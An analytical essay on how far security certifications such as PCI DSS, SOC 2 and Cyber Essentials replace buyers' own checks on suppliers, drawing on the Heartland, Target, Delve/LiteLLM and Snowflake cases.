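A certificate can only replace checks that a buyer would otherwise have made, and most UK businesses make none. In DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 15% of businesses said they reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked at the wider supply chain. The share reviewing immediate suppliers was 12% among micro firms and 48% among large ones. A business that does no checking would increase its diligence by asking suppliers for Cyber Essentials. But only 17% of businesses had heard of the scheme, so few are in a position to ask for it, and only 5% held the certificate themselves.

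Even among medium and large businesses, the longitudinal survey found that only 28% had formally assessed suppliers' security risks in the past year. Between two interviews, organisations stopped formal assessment at a higher rate (37%) than they started it (16%). The survey does not link organisations stopping to certificates, and smaller budgets or a change of staff could explain it equally well.

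Security professionals describe much more active buyers. In August 2025 ISC2, a membership body for the profession, surveyed 1,062 people with cybersecurity responsibilities at organisations that use outside IT suppliers. Asked what their organisations require of suppliers, 77% named compliance with standards such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2, the most common answer, and 71% named audits, attestations or assessments. These results differ from the UK figures largely because ISC2 surveyed a different group. It left out organisations with no outside IT suppliers or nobody responsible for security, and it did not limit the survey to the UK.

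In ISC2's survey, 70% of respondents said their organisations also assessed suppliers' risks on a regular schedule, so the results do not show that standards have replaced other checks. ISC2 did not ask whether those assessments were shorter for certified suppliers. The clearest gap was among the 9% of organisations that evaluated suppliers only when they first took them on. If such a buyer accepted a Cyber Essentials certificate at the start of a three-year contract, the certificate would expire within the first year, and the buyer might never learn whether the supplier had renewed it.

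## Card payments: who paid when certified companies were breached

The Cyber Essentials evaluation recorded how much time buyers saved, but not whether the checks they dropped would have prevented a loss. Payment card breaches offer better evidence on losses. Investigators examine the breached company, and the card networks then decide whether it was meeting PCI DSS, the security standard for card data, and what it owes.

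When a customer pays by card, the shop usually sends the card details through a payment processor, which connects the shop to the bank that issued the card. The shop chooses the processor and can look it up on Visa's public list of compliant providers. If thieves steal card numbers from the processor, the issuing banks have to replace the cards, although they had no say in choosing the processor.

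### Heartland

Heartland Payment Systems was the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States when it announced a breach in January 2009, according to Electronic Payments International. The security company Trustwave had assessed it against PCI DSS, issued a report on compliance in March 2008 and updated the report in April. Trustwave's staff worked partly on site, interviewed 18 employees and reviewed 17 documents. In a statement quoted in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), Heartland said it had passed in each of the previous five years.

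Heartland kept card data on a payment network and used a separate corporate network for email and other office work. In late December 2007, before this assessment began, attackers broke into the corporate network through a web application called Payroll Manager. They used SQL injection, the textbook attack that several seal providers' scans had missed. Heartland noticed within two days and tried to remove the malware, but some of it stayed until January 2009. By mid-May 2008 the attackers had reached the payment network, which had at least three connections to the corporate one. They stole more than 88 million card numbers before Heartland closed the breach in October, two days after Visa contacted it about fraud reports.

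Trustwave also scanned Heartland's systems for vulnerabilities, but the scans left out Payroll Manager because Heartland treated the corporate network as separate. The scanning rules made Heartland responsible for defining the scope, though it could ask Trustwave for help. Yet three worksheets in the compliance report mentioned access to the payment network through a VPN, an encrypted connection for remote users. Heartland's insurers later cited testimony from experts on both sides to argue that this connection brought the corporate network into the assessment's scope.

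Trustwave relied on Heartland, the company it was assessing, to disclose intrusions, and it may not have known about the attack. According to an internal Trustwave email, Heartland described the December incident as a vulnerability it had found on its own, not as an intrusion. A Trustwave employee and the insurers' expert both testified that evidence of an intrusion would have led to a much closer examination.

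Visa calculated under its own rules that Heartland owed $138 million. Heartland agreed to pay card issuers up to $60 million, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010). A month later, Visa (2010) announced that the issuers of more than 97% of eligible cards had accepted. If Visa's calculation reflected the issuers' real losses, the issuers bore more than half of those losses. Other card networks, banks, consumers and government agencies also brought claims against Heartland. Heartland's insurers paid $30 million, the most their policies allowed, but its total losses were far higher.

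The settlement with Visa did not compensate merchants, and it is unclear what the breach cost those that used Heartland. They did not have to find another processor, because Visa let Heartland keep operating under stricter conditions. Visa had removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers by March 12, 2009 (*Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay*, 2009), and restored it on May 4 after a new assessment (Fox Rothschild, *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance*, 2009).

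### Target

Target, one of the largest US retail chains, was also breached soon after passing an assessment. Its finance chief, John Mulligan, told a Senate hearing that Target's systems had been certified as compliant in September 2013, Digital Transactions reported. The assessor was again Trustwave, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. That November and December, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers and the contact details of up to 70 million customers.

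The attackers got in through a small heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to Target's network. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) found that the contractor did not appear to follow accepted security practices. It also suggested that Target had not properly isolated its most sensitive systems, because the attackers were able to move from less sensitive parts of the network to customer data. In both breaches, the attackers crossed an internal boundary meant to protect card data. Mulligan gave no details of the assessment, so it is not known whether the assessor tested that boundary or looked at the contractor's access.

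Target had reported $248 million in breach costs by the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. Target was both the breached company and the merchant, so this was also the merchant's cost. Issuing banks had to cancel and replace cards, and two of them sued for at least $5 million.

### Was any breached company compliant?

After the Heartland breach, Visa said that no compliant merchant had been compromised, according to InfoWatch's *Heartland data breach damages still mounting*. Heartland objected that its systems had not changed significantly between April 2008, when it passed its assessment, and May, when its payment network was breached. Electronic Payments International quoted this objection alongside a statement from RBS WorldPay, another breached processor, which had received its report on compliance in June 2008 and also expected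 to be removed from Visa's list of compliant companies.

Heartland's certificate was probably wrong on the day Trustwave issued it. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, wrote that Heartland "fell out of compliance" some time after the April assessment, but the malware had been on the corporate network since December, and Trustwave's own report mentioned VPN access to the payment network. If those weaknesses broke the rules in May, they very probably broke them in April too.

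Visa used the findings of a forensic investigation by Verizon Business to identify specific violations at Heartland, including Payroll Manager's weakness to SQL injection and the VPN connections between the two networks. It did not treat the breach itself as proof of non-compliance, which would have made its statement circular. A breached company could in principle have passed such an examination.

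Even so, the statement is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because investigators who look hard enough will find a violation at most companies. Suppose a standard has 200 requirements and a typical company has a 1% chance of failing each one on any given day (these figures are invented). If the failures are independent, the chance that the company meets all 200 is

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

A thorough investigator would find the other 87% of companies non-compliant, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Even if compliance did nothing to stop attackers, ten breached companies would all fail the investigation about 24% of the time. To show that compliance protects companies, Visa would have to compare breached companies with unbreached ones examined just as thoroughly.

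Visa had reasonable grounds for not accepting the certificate as a defence. It warned on every page of its list of compliant providers that an assessment was only a "snapshot" and did not guarantee that controls would stay in place. When Heartland argued that Trustwave's report proved its compliance, Visa replied that the forensic investigation had been more thorough. Excusing certified companies from paying would also give companies more reason to choose a lenient assessor and to keep quiet about incidents like the one in December 2007.

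But Visa was not neutral, because it enforced the rules, decided whether Heartland had broken them, and sought compensation for its own member banks. Its position also meant that the certificate gave Heartland very little protection. Heartland needed an approved assessor's validation to stay in business, but that validation did not count as proof of compliance after a breach.

Visa's statement does not help a merchant choose a processor, because the merchant can see only which processors have a certificate, not which are truly compliant. The merchant needs to know how often certificate holders suffer breaches, and Heartland, RBS WorldPay and Target all count as failures on that measure. These three cases show that "validated" and "compliant" can mean quite different things, but they do not give a failure rate, because many other companies held certificates and had no known breach.

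Merchants may have given this difference little thought. In Forrester's *Beyond the Heartland Incident*, an analyst argued that merchants cared mainly about price and chose the cheapest "compliant" processor, which encouraged processors to do the minimum to pass. If so, the badge had replaced almost all of the merchants' own checks. This was the analyst's judgement rather than a measurement of what merchants checked.

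### Attempts to make the assessor pay

Trustwave faced lawsuits from banks that had never hired it, from one of its customers, and from insurers suing in place of a customer.

Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave for negligence on March 24, 2014, and sought to represent other banks in a class action. The two banks complained that they had to pay to replace cards although they had done nothing to cause the breach, according to American Banker's *N.Y. Bank Drops Lawsuit Against Target and Trustwave*. Digital Transactions called the suit a rare attempt to hold a PCI service provider liable.

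The suit ended after a week, when Trustmark withdrew on March 28 and Green Bank on March 31. Both withdrew without prejudice, which left them free to sue again, and neither gave a reason in its filing. Larose (2014), in *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave*, attributed the withdrawal to an erroneous allegation against Trustwave. The banks had alleged that Trustwave monitored Target's network, which Trustwave denied. eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave* noted that Trustwave's statement did not mention whether it had carried out Target's PCI assessment. No court ruled on whether an assessor owes anything to banks that rely on its work.

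Affinity Gaming, which runs 11 casinos, had a contract with Trustwave, but for a different service, having hired it in October 2013 to investigate and contain a card breach. Affinity alleged that a second security firm later found that Trustwave had missed part of the breach and left the attackers a way back in. In September 2016, in *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc*, the US District Court for the District of Nevada let the claims for breach of contract and fraud go ahead. It dismissed the claims for gross negligence and negligent misrepresentation but allowed Affinity to amend them. The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Law360's *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc* lists no later developments.

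The ruling helps to explain why banks have weak claims against assessors. Under the economic loss doctrine, which Delaware and Nevada both apply, a plaintiff generally cannot sue for negligence over purely financial losses. A customer like Affinity can sue under its contract instead, but a bank that has to replace thousands of cards usually has no contract with the assessor.

Heartland's insurers were in the best position to recover their losses, because they took over Heartland's rights under its contracts. Lexington had paid $20 million and Beazley $10 million, and in 2018 they demanded that Trustwave reimburse them. Trustwave asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed nothing. The insurers then sued in Illinois, as Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reported, and brought counterclaims in Delaware. In 2019 the Delaware court dismissed most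 of the counterclaims because they were filed too late. Only the indemnity claims, which were based on Trustwave's contractual promise to cover certain losses, survived.

In March 2024 the court refused to decide these claims for either side without a trial. The 2007 contract, which governed the compliance report, contained an indemnity for claims caused by Trustwave's breach of its warranties. It also capped Trustwave's liability at the fees it had received, which the insurers put at $80,000, less than 0.3% of the $30 million they wanted. The judge found it unclear whether the cap applied to the indemnity, but held that it was enforceable if it did. The court also left for trial whether an earlier set of scans fell under a different contract with a more generous indemnity, whether Trustwave had done its work properly, and whether Heartland had broken the contract by not fully disclosing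 the December attack.

The judge reasoned that a security firm does not automatically become its customers' insurer, and that firms without such caps would have to raise their prices dramatically. The arithmetic supports this. If one customer in 100 had a $30 million loss that the assessor had to cover, the assessor would need about $300,000 from each customer for these payments alone, nearly four times Heartland's fees. The judge also thought the cap motivated Trustwave to make reasonable efforts because it put the firm's profits at risk. This is less convincing, because with the same one-in-100 chance, an $80,000 cap gives the assessor an expected liability of only $800 per customer, which would hardly pay for a few more hours of investigation. Trustwave's reputation may matter more, but Target was still using the firm's services four years after the Heartland breach became public.

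The court rejected some of Trustwave's defences. The contract stated that Trustwave's services did not guarantee compliance or security, but the judge held that this did not cancel its promise to work in a "professional and workmanlike manner". Trustwave also suggested that it could not have made Heartland clean up its network more thoroughly. The judge disagreed, because Heartland needed an assessor's approval to stay in business. Trustwave's liability for the Heartland assessment was still undecided when the court ruled in March 2024, 16 years after it was done. In a similar case over a breach at another processor, Euronet, a Delaware court dismissed some claims against Trustwave and let others proceed, according to JD Supra.

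### Writing down who does what

A rule in the current version of PCI DSS is meant to prevent one cause of such disputes. A company that shares card data with a provider, or uses a provider that could affect the security of that data, must keep a record of which requirements the provider meets, which the company meets itself and which they share. Allstream's responsibility matrix is such a record written by a supplier. The example below is for an invented shop that takes payments at its tills and through a processor's online checkout page.

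| Requirement | Responsible | What the processor does | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect stored card numbers | Processor | Encrypts the numbers and controls the keys | Stores no card numbers |
| Check card terminals for tampering | Shop | Nothing | Inspects the terminals and trains staff to spot changes |
| Control access to the payment dashboard | Shared | Provides separate logins and multi-factor authentication | Turns on multi-factor authentication and closes the accounts of staff who leave |

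The third row is the most useful because each side could easily assume that the other had taken care of access. The record turns the customer-side controls assumed in a supplier's document into tasks that the shop can assign to a named person. It also reduces harmful displacement, because a shop that fills in the table can see which duties the processor's certificate does not cover.

Such a record would probably not have protected Heartland's merchants. They would have written "processor" next to the requirement to separate the payment network from other systems, and Trustwave's report would have appeared to confirm that Heartland met it. The record shows who is responsible for a control, but not whether the control works. It might have helped Target more if Target had listed the heating contractor as a provider that could affect card security and written down who would control the contractor's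 access. But a retailer could easily leave such a contractor off the list because the contractor never handles card data.

There appears to be no public figure for how many companies keep this record or update it when their systems change. Many smaller merchants assess themselves, so no outsider checks whether the record exists. Few businesses in the UK breaches survey check their suppliers, which gives some reason to doubt that companies widely keep and update the record, although the survey includes many businesses with no card data to protect.

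## SOC 2 reports and the Delve affair

In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, a US startup that sells software for getting through security audits, of writing the auditors' conclusions for hundreds of SOC 2 reports before any auditor saw the evidence. Delve denies this. The alleged failure is more basic than Trustwave's at Heartland, where Trustwave missed the intrusion but did carry out an assessment. If the accusation is true, buyers who accepted those reports skipped checks that nobody else had done.

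### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

Auditors used SAS 70 reports to check financial statements, but buyers came to treat them as proof of security. The research firm Gartner criticised this practice in 2010. An auditor can confirm that a payroll supplier's totals are correct without finding out whether a hacker could copy employees' bank details.

SOC reports followed in 2011. According to the Journal of Accountancy, SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial reporting, which was SAS 70's original purpose, while SOC 2 reports cover security and the other four categories. SOC 2 reports are meant only for readers who know enough about the supplier's system and services to understand them, but anyone can see a SOC 2 logo on a website.

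The new reports were therefore a much better match for what buyers wanted to know, but suppliers still decide what the audit covers and hire the auditor. They also select the controls that they believe meet the criteria. For example, one supplier might limit access to customer data by reviewing all accounts every quarter, while another might make accounts expire automatically. Because the controls differ, a buyer has to read the auditor's tests to find out what a particular report is worth.

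### Fast audits and peer review

Dozens of companies now sell software that helps suppliers prepare for SOC 2. The software can save work because auditors can pull evidence straight from a supplier's systems instead of collecting dozens of screenshots. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot give the audit opinion. The Journal of Accountancy reported in February 2026 that some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to which they send their clients.

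The practitioners in that article worry that an accountant who depends on a vendor for referrals may accept too short a deadline, or go along with a vendor that promises clients a good result. Either would put the accountant's independence in doubt. A rushed auditor may also take the client's word for things that need testing. For example, a firm that signs 1,000 reports a year with five examiners, each working 1,800 hours, could spend an average of nine hours on each report, including planning and writing.

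Terry O'Brien of Schellman, the firm that audited OneTrust, told the Journal of Accountancy that some providers' reports differ only in the client's logo. O'Brien and the other practitioners in the article work for firms that compete with low-priced auditors, and the article has no figures on how often fast audits go wrong. *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from the compliance firm RISCPoint, compares the market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron fraud. RISCPoint also has an interest in the matter. Software that gathers evidence automatically should make good audits cheaper too, so a low price doesn't prove that an audit is bad.

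The accounting profession checks audit firms through peer review, in which accountants from another firm examine a firm's procedures and a sample of its past work, usually every three years. AICPA members must take part. But according to SOC2Auditors, a website about choosing an auditor, a firm can hold a state licence without joining the AICPA, and a member can fail its review. A buyer who doubts a report should therefore check both the auditor's licence and its latest peer review.

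A clean peer review is only moderately reassuring because the reviewers see so little of the work. Suppose a firm signs 500 reports a year, one in twenty is badly done, and the reviewer reads three. The chance that the reviewer picks at least one of the bad ones is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Copied reports should be easier to catch, since the reviewer only has to compare two of them. The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating audit firms a badge. The badge would help buyers only if earning it involved more testing than peer review does now.

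### What the whistleblower alleged

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million, and Kocalar told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. In December 2025, an anonymous email had warned a few hundred of Delve's clients that a public spreadsheet linked to their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik wrote to clients that a document with links to "draft audit reports" had been public by mistake, but assured them that their audits were valid.

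One recipient was not convinced and compared notes with people at other Delve clients. This led to *Delve*, a long pseudonymous post by DeepDelver (2026) based on 575 leaked files. Of these, 494 were SOC 2 reports, including 259 Type 2 reports, for which the auditor is supposed to test the controls over a period of time. One sentence about security software appeared word for word in 493 of the 494 reports. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable conclusion before the client had described its company or signed anything.

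All 259 Type 2 reports also listed the same four controls as untestable because no event had triggered them. Apparently, no client had experienced a security incident, significantly changed staff roles or lost a customer during the period covered. The fourth control was cyber insurance, but the result listed for it referred to incidents and did not mention a policy.

DeepDelver also described being a Delve client. The client company accepted ready-made minutes for a board meeting that never took place, and its report then stated that the board had independent directors, although its only members were the founders. The process took about four hours, plus two hours per employee, while doing the same work properly later took the company more than 200 hours. Delve first asked for $15,000 but came down to $6,000, which included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired testers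 try to break into a system. Even if everything else had been free, that price would have left only $30 an hour for the testers, and the test never took place.

### How good is Delve's answer?

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve rejected the main accusation. It wrote that it only collects evidence and prepares a draft, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Delve called overlap between reports normal because many companies adopt the same controls, and said its report templates came from the auditors. It described the ready-made minutes as starting points that clients had to edit.

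Shared templates are a good explanation for identical lists of controls, but not for identical results. Suppose each client had a 90% chance of losing no customers during a three-month period. The chance that all 259 lost none would be

0.90^259 ≈ 0.0000000000014

or less than one in 500 billion. The calculation assumes that the clients are independent of each other, and the 90% is a guess, but no realistic figure for a group of software startups would make the result likely. Somebody almost certainly wrote that sentence without checking whether it was true of each client.

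Delve's account could still be right if the auditors replaced the drafted results with their own before signing. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports and found that only the auditor's digital signature had changed, giving two companies as examples and asserting that the same was true of the rest. An auditor could also have done the tests properly and left the standard wording in place, but the report would still have misled its readers.

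The evidence for copied results is strong, assuming the files are genuine. The evidence that Delve's leaders intended to deceive anyone is weaker, because it depends much more on one anonymous author's reading of emails, sales calls and a spreadsheet. That author was a dissatisfied client who admits sending buyers untrue answers.

### Re-audits, Y Combinator and the AICPA

On April 3, 2026, the founders published a video calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve also said that day that a malicious actor had posed as a customer and breached its systems, according to Infinity Compliance's timeline. This may be true, but how somebody obtained the reports is irrelevant to whether the auditors had tested anything.

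The next day, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar played this down, and it does not show what Y Combinator concluded about the reports.

Kaushik apologised on the same day and offered every client a free new audit and penetration test. According to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve also dropped substandard audit firms from its network, and Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. In March, Delve had said that the network consisted of established firms that other compliance platforms also used. It now conceded that some auditors were not good enough, but not that it had written their conclusions. The audit firm Accorp, which DeepDelver identified as Delve's preferred SOC 2 auditor, has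 publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

The offer covered only part of the clients' losses. If a proper audit takes 200 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, it costs the client $15,000 even if the auditor charges nothing. Clients also had to answer for what they had told their own customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certificates, and DeepDelver gave fellow clients a similar warning.

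The AICPA has posted an undated notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. The AICPA promises action against any members who broke professional standards, had no licence or were not enrolled in peer review, and it can refer other firms to state boards of accountancy. These powers apply to auditors, whereas Delve is a software company. As of early December 2026, no outcome appears to be public.

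### LiteLLM

BerriAI maintains LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway that lets a company's programs send requests to many AI models. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, which summarised the court filings and press reports, BerriAI advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications that it had obtained through Delve.

In March 2026 attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository where programmers download Python packages. They uploaded two malicious versions that collected passwords and API keys from any computer that installed them. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, they were available for only about 40 minutes, but thousands of systems downloaded them automatically. One victim was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including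 video interviews and passports.

A sound audit might well have failed to prevent this attack. BerriAI could have limited the audit to its paid service, leaving out the free package. Even with the package in scope, the auditor might have confirmed that a second programmer reviews every code change. The attackers could bypass that review by using the stolen credentials to upload their own version straight to PyPI. The auditor would also have tested a sample of events from earlier months, and the attack lasted less than an hour.

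A good auditor might have asked who could publish new versions and how long their credentials stayed valid. If BerriAI had then switched to credentials that expire after each release, the thieves might have had nothing useful to steal. A real audit would have lowered the chance of this attack, though nobody can now determine by how much. The allegations about Delve's reports in general do not establish how good BerriAI's own security was.

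LiteLLM's users had a more dependable defence, which was to set their systems to install only a particular version of the package that they had already tested. Systems set up this way would not have installed the two new versions. Customers control this setting, so an auditor examining BerriAI would not have tested whether Mercor used it.

### The lawsuit against Delve

At least five groups of plaintiffs sued Mercor in the first week of April. One suit, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, in federal court in Texas, also names Delve and BerriAI. Its plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports and that LiteLLM's certifications gave companies such as Mercor false confidence. The allegations were unproven when ComplianceHub.Wiki described the case in April, and class actions of this kind rarely reach a judgment within eight months.

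To hold Delve responsible for the breach, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that a genuine audit would have made a difference. They may also have to show that somebody at Mercor, which was not a Delve client, relied on LiteLLM's badges. A programmer can install LiteLLM with one command, without asking the purchasing department, and other software can install it automatically. If nobody at Mercor looked at the badges, the badges did not lead Mercor to skip any checks, however bad the audit was.

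The plaintiffs also point out that LiteLLM dropped Delve after the breach and announced that it would get new certifications through Vanta, a competitor. They read this as an admission that the old certifications were inadequate. But a company in LiteLLM's position would have wanted a new auditor to calm its customers whether or not it thought the old audit was sound.

Mercor's contractors, whose data the thieves took, had even less say than the banks in the Heartland case. They had handed over passports and Social Security numbers to get work, and had no reason to know that LiteLLM existed. One of the California suits proposes a class of more than 40,000 people. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey in which data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 typically paid $1 to $5 per person, which would come to between $40,000 and $200,000 for 40,000 people. ComplianceHub.Wiki expects a higher amount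 in this case because the data is sensitive. The law firm Hausfeld filed a further suit on April 21, and its *Mercor Data Breach* describes the connection to LiteLLM as only "reportedly" the cause.

### Which warning signs could buyers see?

A buyer could find some of the problems that DeepDelver described by reading a single report carefully. To find the others, a buyer had to compare several reports or ask for the evidence behind them.

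| Warning sign | What a buyer needed to spot it |
|---|---|
| The supplier claimed that the audit covered all five categories, but the tests covered only security | One report: compare the supplier's statement with the list of tests |
| The result for the insurance control was about incidents | One report, read test by test |
| The supplier described safeguards that no auditor had tested | One report: compare the description with the tests |
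| Different suppliers had the same results in the same odd wording | Reports from at least two Delve clients |
| Board meetings and penetration tests had never taken place | The minutes or the test report, plus some questions |

The first sign, a report that promises privacy but has no privacy tests, should have been the easiest to catch. According to DeepDelver, it appeared in every Type 2 report that went through Accorp. A buyer can notice it without knowing much about security. Comparing the report's promises with its tests might take an hour, and by the arithmetic in the first section, a check that short is worth doing even when problems are rare.

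The untested controls would have been much harder to recognise as a warning. Many startups go three months without a security incident, and an honest auditor would then also write that incident response could not be tested. The wording became suspicious only when somebody had 259 copies of it. A large company that buys from many startups might have had two or three copies in its files, but it could have noticed the repetition only if it kept the reports in one place and the same person read them.

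Reading the auditor's name was not enough either. DeepDelver obtained the SOC 2 report for Lovable, an AI company that used Delve but had a different auditor, Prescient Assurance. Its tests were specific to Lovable, and DeepDelver accepted that Prescient had written them. But the system description contained Delve's standard sentences about safeguards, some of which were not among the controls Prescient tested. Buyers should give the tested controls much more weight than the description.

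### Do buyers read the reports?

Many people who write about SOC 2 are sure that buyers don't read the reports. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* asserts that almost nobody along the chain from auditor to buyer reads them, but it offers no figures, and neither did NCC Group when it made a similar remark. Delve's founders apparently took the same view. They told DeepDelver's company that practically all Fortune 500 companies accepted Delve's reports blindly, but this was a sales pitch to a client that was about to leave.

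DeepDelver's own experience was more mixed. "Quite a few" large customers ticked a box without looking at the company's report or security page. Others didn't take the report at face value and asked the company to prove its claims. The company lost several deals because it got stuck in these reviews. This account is first-hand, but it comes from one anonymous supplier. Suppliers can see which questions a buyer asks, but they often can't tell whether anyone has opened the report.

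The way the problem became public also suggests, indirectly, that few buyers read the reports closely. If each of the 494 suppliers showed its report to ten buyers, buyers had almost 5,000 chances to notice something odd. Yet the public learned of the problem from a leaked spreadsheet and one of Delve's own clients, not from a buyer. However, buyers who noticed a problem may have quietly chosen another supplier, particularly if they had agreed to keep the report confidential. Some of the leaked files were also unfinished drafts that no buyer had received.

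Suppliers could provide much better evidence. Many share their SOC 2 reports through online portals, which can record who opens a file. If a supplier signed 100 new customers in a year and only 30 opened the report, at most 30 read it on the portal. The supplier could also check whether the other 70 sent shorter questionnaires than customers did before it had a report. Shorter questionnaires would be a direct sign that the report was replacing buyers' own checks. There appear to be no published figures of this kind.

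Buyers who kept sending questionnaires did not necessarily learn more. DeepDelver's company had Delve's software answer about 70% of the questions, drawing on the same inaccurate policies that Delve had supplied for the audit. The software's answers included a false claim that the company had done a 200-hour penetration test, which the company did not correct. The claim became a problem when buyers asked to see the test report.

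Suppose there is a 10% chance of a defect that would cost the buyer $400,000. If a questionnaire costs $5,000 to send and review but catches only one defect in ten, it prevents $4,000 in losses on average, so it is not worth sending under the decision rule from the first section. Asking for the penetration test report might take $200 of staff time. If that catches half of the defects, it prevents $20,000 in losses on average.

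## Snowflake in 2024: a certified service and the controls left to its customers

In spring 2024, criminals stole data from large companies' accounts with Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing business data. Snowflake had SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several other badges. Unlike in the Delve affair, there is no strong reason to suspect that the auditors skipped their work. The attackers logged in with stolen passwords belonging to customers' users, and Snowflake's contract made customers responsible for protecting those passwords.

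### What the badges covered

Snowflake's *Security Addendum* (2024) was part of its customer contract when the attacks began. In it, Snowflake promised audits at least once a year for SOC 1, SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and three other ISO standards. In a July 2024 security presentation, Snowflake (2024) listed the reports and certificates it held. Snowflake promised PCI DSS validation for only two editions, so a retailer that had bought another edition could not rely on it.

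Under the addendum, Snowflake's own staff needed a VPN, a password and multi-factor authentication (MFA) to reach the systems that ran the service. Customers managed their own users. They had to keep passwords confidential, set suitable rules for password length and expiry, and decide what each user could access. Snowflake supplied logs of some account activity for customers to analyse. The addendum explicitly required MFA from customers only for data subject to stricter standards, such as PCI DSS or the US health privacy law HIPAA.

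An auditor could examine this arrangement carefully and still give a clean opinion. For example, the auditor might check 25 Snowflake engineers and correctly find that all of them use MFA, even though a customer's analyst could log in to the same service with only a password. Snowflake treats its audit reports as confidential, so the customer-side controls listed in its SOC 2 report are not public. However, the addendum did tell all customers that they were responsible for passwords.

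### How the attackers got in

Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, investigated the attacks and published its findings in June 2024. It traced most of the stolen logins to infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. The infected computers did not belong to Snowflake. According to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*, the attackers probably compiled their list of logins from several collections of infostealer data. They then logged in as ordinary users, copied the companies' data and demanded money from them.

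TechTarget reported that the attacks began by April 14. Snowflake first detected them on May 23, more than five weeks later, according to teiss' *Judicial panel transfers Snowflake data breach cases to District of Montana*.

Cybersecurity Dive and iTnews reported that the breached accounts had three weaknesses in common: they did not require MFA, the stolen passwords still worked, and the customers had not limited logins to trusted network addresses. Fixing any one of these weaknesses could have stopped many of the attacks.

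The Stack's *Mandiant confirms 165 Snowflake breach victims* quotes Mandiant's finding that at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had previously exposed credentials. The oldest exposure dated from November 2020, almost three and a half years before the attacks. Snowflake would have gone through about three annual audits in that time, but the auditor was not responsible for checking whether customers had changed their passwords.

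Snowflake and Mandiant notified about 165 customers that they were potentially exposed. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) goes further and says at least 165 organisations had data stolen. The largest reported theft was from Ticketmaster, which lost 560 million customer records containing contact information, order details and event data. Advance Auto Parts and the department store Neiman Marcus lost personal information about consumers and employees.

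### Careless customers or a dangerous default?

According to teiss, Snowflake maintained that nobody had broken into its platform and that customers were responsible for controls such as MFA. In a joint statement with the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, Snowflake (2024) reported no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its platform had caused the attacks. Both firms were working with Snowflake, so the statement was not fully independent, but stolen customer passwords are enough to explain the attacks.

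Many of the customers had also neglected basic precautions, letting the same passwords work for years and from any network. Mandiant wrote of "missed opportunities" to secure these credentials.

The claim that customers ignored a stated duty is weaker for MFA. In April 2024 the addendum told customers to configure access controls "appropriately". A careful reader could have taken this to include MFA, or could have concluded that MFA was optional for other data because Snowflake explicitly required it only for data under stricter standards.

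The opposing argument is that Snowflake made these breaches predictable by requiring only a password by default. According to Vumetric's *Snowflake lets admins make MFA mandatory across all user accounts* (2024), MFA was off by default in July 2024, and individual users had to enable it. Snowflake introduced a policy only that month that let administrators require MFA for all users in an account. Until then, a customer could persuade its users one by one or send their logins through a separate identity service, as Snowflake did with Okta for its own corporate systems. If 95% of a customer's 400 users turned MFA on, 20 accounts would still be open to anyone with the password.

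An attacker also used stolen credentials to enter a former Snowflake employee's demonstration account, which had neither Okta nor MFA. The account contained no sensitive data and was not connected to Snowflake's production systems, so the incident does not contradict Snowflake's explanation of the main attacks. But it shows how easily an account can be left without an optional protection, even at a company that requires it elsewhere.

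Both sides have a good case because either could have prevented most of the thefts. Customers had the more immediate duty, since the data and the users were theirs. Snowflake could more easily fix the problem for everyone, by changing one default instead of relying on every customer to notice the same gap. It also had reason to expect stolen passwords, because Mandiant found hundreds of exposed Snowflake logins dating back to 2020.

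### What Snowflake changed

Snowflake began changing its defaults within months. In September 2024 it announced that accounts created from October would require MFA for all human users. In December it announced that it would block all password-only logins by November 2025, which would extend the protection to older accounts.

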